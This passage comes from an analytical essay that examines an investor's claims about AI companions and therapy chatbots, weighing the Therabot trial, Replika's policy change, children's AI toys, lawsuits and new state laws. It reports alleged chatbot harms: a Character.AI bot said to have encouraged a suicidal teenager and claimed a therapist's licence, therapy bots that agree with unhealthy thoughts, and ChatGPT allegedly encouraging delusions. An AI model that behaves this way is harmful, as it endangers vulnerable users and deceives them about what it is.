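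There is no sign, though, that he was promoting a companion company he already partly owned. A copy of his LinkedIn profile in The Network Search's *Rex Woodbury* lists 23 Daybreak investments, three of them unnamed, and describes none as an AI companion. One of them, Marble Health, connects teenagers with mental health providers. He also named no companion company in Digital Native when he announced another $100 million in 2026.

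The closest Daybreak investment is Amori, a dating app whose AI coaches read a user's text messages and give advice in character, as "Christie the Blunt Bestie" or "Tabitha the Wise Aunt". This is roughly the relationship coaching Woodbury describes in his essay. The essay doesn't mention Amori, and it is unclear whether Daybreak had invested by then. His financial interest therefore seems to be mainly in the market as a whole, which is a weaker reason for suspicion than a stake in Replika would be.

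Woodbury also predicted that businesses that have nothing to do with AI would boom in 2026, because "most people are yearning for 'human' experiences". He agrees completely with the talent agent Ari Emanuel, who is investing in live events on the theory that AI will give people more free time, which they will want to spend in the real world. Woodbury says he would like to find start-ups that act on the same theory.

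An investor can sensibly back both, since some people may want to go to a concert one night and talk to a chatbot another. But if the yearning is as widespread as Woodbury says, many people may use AI companions only until they find something better, and subscription revenue depends on users staying.

His other example is Tin Can, which makes a screen-free device that children use to talk to their friends. It raised $12 million from the venture firm Greylock, and Woodbury calls it a technology company built for parents who are tired of technology. Tin Can also complicates his case for AI friends, because it uses technology for companionship, as he recommends, but requires the child to have a friend to call.

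## Dependence, therapy and children: the harms he acknowledges and those he leaves out

In May 2023, Woodbury wrote in Digital Native that AI companions "will need strict guardrails, of course, particularly around children". Near the end of his April 2025 essay, he wrote, "Of course we need guardrails". He doesn't say in either essay what the guardrails should be or who should impose them.

His examples of companions going wrong are mostly fictional, which also makes it hard to tell which harms he has in mind. The 2023 line follows a mention of *M3GAN*, a horror film about a child's robot companion. In 2025 he complains that films and television have made people uneasy about AI. He worries about companions crowding out friends and slipping in advertisements, but by then users, psychologists and a bereaved mother had described harms that he doesn't mention.

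### Replika's change of 2023

Early in 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay from the app. Woodbury writes that users were "devastated" and that many grieved for romantic partners. The company then restored the feature for users who had signed up before the ban. Woodbury tells this story in both essays, but in the second he dates it to "last year", a year too late.

Woodbury treats the episode as evidence of demand. In Digital Native he follows it with the example of LovePlus and concludes that "humans want connection". He later cites Replika's early success as proof that people will pay for a companion with no practical use. He is right that people don't grieve over a product they don't care about. But the episode also shows that a company can change someone's partner overnight without asking, and that whether the user gets the partner back may depend on when they opened an account.

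The company may have had good reasons for the ban. Replika's users must be 18, but Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, notes that they only have to type in a date of birth, which a child can easily fake. Removing sexual content is the kind of guardrail Woodbury might want. The ban hurt people because it came after they had grown attached, which is a reason to decide on guardrails before millions of people have companions.

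In a survey of 1,006 adult Replika users, most of them students, 90% described their companion as "human-like", and people often used it as a friend and a therapist at the same time, according to After Babel, a newsletter by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. One user said that "Replika is always there for me", but no company can guarantee that a chatbot will stay available. When another app, Soulmate, closed in 2023, a user named Mike lost a chatbot he called Anne. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*.

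But grief is different from dependence, which is use that a person finds hard to reduce even though it harms other parts of their life. People can mourn a companion that did them only good, as they mourn a dog. One person in the Replika survey felt "dependent" on the app for their mental health, but a single remark doesn't show how common this is. The definition better fits the accounts of some teenagers, who describe losing sleep, doing worse at school, and returning to chatbots after trying to stop.

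Woodbury's 2025 essay doesn't discuss dependence. He takes users' distress at losing a companion as a sign of how much it was worth to them, but the distress could also come from dependence.

### The A+ for AI therapists

In January 2025, Woodbury predicted in Digital Native's *25 Predictions for 2025 (Part II)* that AI therapists would "actually…improve mental health". He expected a backlash but thought the bots would "move the metrics that matter". As an example, he told a Character.AI bot called "Therapist" about stress and anxiety, and thought its reply might help many people "a lot".

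His argument is mainly about access. He accepts that people should see human therapists, but many Americans can't. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reports that only 43% of American adults with a mental health condition receive treatment, and that about 55% of counties have no practising psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker. Comparing a chatbot with an ideal therapist is therefore irrelevant for someone in one of those counties.

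In December Woodbury gave his prediction an A+. His only evidence was a trial of a different bot, Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth, his old university, had been developing since 2019. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, covered 210 adults recruited through Meta advertisements, all with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and for another four they could talk to it without prompts. On average they used it for about six hours.

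According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% among those with generalised anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among people at risk of eating disorders.

Woodbury quotes all three figures in both April and December, but never mentions the control group, which improved too. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot users and by 4.2 points among people on the waiting list. People without the bot therefore improved slightly more than half as much. The 3.7-point difference is still good evidence that Therabot helped, but the benefit is a good deal smaller than 51% suggests.

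The participants also knew whether they had the bot, which could have affected how they rated their own symptoms. About 27% were already receiving other treatment. Because they volunteered through online advertisements, the participants were probably more open to AI than most patients.

Woodbury also quotes Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, who said the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so Jacobson was comparing his results with those of other studies. That is reasonable, but it's weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

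### Was it the first study?

Woodbury calls the trial "the first ever study on AI therapy". Dartmouth more narrowly called it the first clinical trial of a *generative* AI therapy chatbot, meaning one that composes its own replies. Researchers had published a randomised trial of Woebot, an older therapy bot, in 2017, and Woodbury had mentioned Woebot in his 2023 essay.

The difference matters for safety because older therapy bots mostly followed decision trees that their designers wrote, so the designers could check the possible replies in advance. Michael Heinz, first author of the Therabot trial, says of his bot that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back".

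For this reason, trained staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and contacted participants another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, a total of 28 interventions for 106 people. At the same rate, a bot with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions over a similar period. Someone would have to pay staff to make them, and a good part of the appeal of AI therapy is that it needs fewer staff.

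Heinz told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Woodbury leaves out this warning, though he probably saw it. His April essay gives a figure from the same article, 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that such platforms can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

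### Character.AI's "Psychologist"

Woodbury's April essay mentions Character.AI's "Psychologist", which he calls an early therapy bot, just before introducing the Therabot results. Sam Zaia, a Character.AI user, made "Psychologist". New Zealand's public broadcaster reported that it had received 78 million messages by January 2024 (RNZ, 2024). The site then had 475 bots with words like "therapist" or "psychologist" in their names, including one called "Hot Therapist".

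Therabot took more than 100,000 hours of human work to develop, and its makers trained it on expert-selected dialogues. Its results are therefore weak evidence about bots that ordinary users make on entertainment sites. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the trial's researchers as writing that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated" for treating symptoms of this severity.

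Zaia has since studied his own bot, "Psychologist". *Perceived benefits and limitations of a generative AI chatbot for mental health* (Zaia, Huthwaite and Mathieson, 2025) draws on 13 survey responses and interviews with eight people. The bot had had more than 200 million interactions by then. Such a study can suggest why some people like the bot, but it can't show whether they get better or what happened to those who stopped using it.

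The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five therapy bots on Character.AI and found that their guardrails could weaken over time, and that the bots could agree with users when they should have challenged unhealthy thoughts. Five bots is a small test, and the federation is a campaigning group. But Woodbury judged "Therapist" by its reply to a remark about stress. If guardrails can weaken over time, a sensible first reply is weak evidence of what a bot will say after several hours with someone who is getting worse.

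Privacy is another risk that Woodbury doesn't mention. The law protects a therapist's notes, but The Week's *Your therapist, the chatbot* points out that chatbot transcripts have no such protection, and a company might have to hand them over in a lawsuit. People who confide in a bot because it feels safer than telling another person may not know this.

When Woodbury invested in teenage mental health, he backed human therapists. *Combatting the Teen Mental Health Crisis*, an earlier Digital Native essay, explains why Daybreak put money into Marble Health, which offers teenagers online group therapy. Marble accepts Medicaid, avoids waiting lists by treating several teenagers at once, and keeps their parents and school counsellors informed. Before investing, Woodbury spoke to 17 therapists and counsellors, one of whom told him that a group helps teenagers see "that they aren't alone".

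This is a more careful answer to the same shortage of therapists, and it weakens the idea that a teenager's only alternative to a chatbot is no help. The essay opens with the statistic that one in ten teenagers attempted suicide in the previous year, while his essay on AI friends doesn't mention suicide.

### Toys, Tolan and teenagers

In 2023 Woodbury was excited about children having AI companions. He compared them to imaginary friends and quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's forecast that a child with one would learn to read and write "much faster and better". In 2025 he predicted that "AI toys will be big". He named Curio, which makes cuddly toys that talk, and pictured children chatting with them about dinosaurs and the solar system. He expected parents to like the toys because they have no screen.

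That addresses one of parents' worries but not what a young child thinks the toy is. The comparison with imaginary friends doesn't help much, because a child makes up everything an imaginary friend says, while a company's software generates the toy's lines. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) cites a survey by the safety company Aura in which nearly half of children aged 7 to 11 said that talking to a digital companion feels like talking to "a character or a friend". The wording is unhelpful because it groups children who think of the companion as a cartoon character with those who think it is a friend, which is a very different view.

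Experts at a workshop run by the Digital Wellness Lab disagreed over whether presenting an AI as a friendly, non-human character helps children or confuses them. Tolan's aliens are such characters, and Woodbury describes the app as "geared toward kids". But according to the Tolan website, the app's makers had "a teen and adult audience in mind", and in late 2024 the minimum age was 13. So Woodbury recommended the app for a younger group than its makers did. They may now expect some younger users too, because Portola's *Privacy Policy* (2026) refers to a separate notice about data from children under 13.

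Tolan also has guardrails that Woodbury could have described. If the company knows that a user is under 18, the app reminds them at least once an hour that it is an AI and that they should take a break. The weakness is that this depends on the company knowing the user is a minor.

Teenagers already use AI companions widely. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media explains that the survey's broad definition covered role-playing with fictional characters as well as talking through feelings, but not homework helpers. Many of the 72% were presumably playing, and the 33% in Gallup's survey who had used AI as a companion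 may be closer to the number Woodbury has in mind.

Common Sense Media rates Character.AI and the other popular companion platforms "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18. Woodbury couldn't have used the survey, which came out three months after his essay, but much of the other evidence was already public.

### Lawsuits and laws

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. His mother sued Character.AI that October, six months before Woodbury's essay. According to The Week, her lawsuit alleges that he became obsessed with one of the site's chatbots, had sexually explicit conversations with it and told it that he planned to kill himself. It also alleges that the bot encouraged him when he expressed doubt. Character.AI offered its condolences, announced new protections for minors, and argued in court that the right to free speech covered its chatbots' output.

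The American Psychological Association cited the case in a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission. Harris (2025) reports that the association warned about chatbots presenting themselves as therapists, and that one bot Setzer talked to had claimed to have a licence. Woodbury published his prediction about AI therapists the next month. He acknowledged that critics wanted people to see human therapists instead, but the association's complaint was that the bots themselves might do harm.

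No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Character.AI settled his mother's case and several others in January 2026. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) notes that courts had treated the chatbot as a product rather than as protected speech. Those rulings only let the claims go forward, and a settlement isn't an admission that the claims were true.

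Lawsuits also can't show how often companions do harm. Among millions of teenage users, some would have died by suicide without ever opening the app, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide don't sue. But Woodbury's evidence could miss rare harms. If a companion led to one death per 100,000 users, a trial with 106 users would almost certainly record none, while an app with 20 million users would have 200 such deaths. Companions could therefore help the average user and still do serious harm to a few, and he would need to consider both before calling them a "net positive".

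By the time Woodbury awarded his A+ in December 2025, Character.AI had stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its bots. Psychiatric Times (2026) called the company's steps "a bold move". A newsletter that grades 25 predictions in a few lines each can't be expected to survey the law, but Woodbury doesn't mention the restriction even though his January example of a helpful AI therapist ran on Character.AI.

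California had also passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Tolan does this more often. The law also lets people sue over violations. Woodbury could support all of these modest rules without changing his argument.

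Deciding which chatbots such rules should cover is harder. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) argues that policymakers gain little by separating AI companions from general chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from features such as flattery. Woodbury's friends who ask ChatGPT for relationship advice, for example, are using a general chatbot.

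Eight state attorneys general sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.
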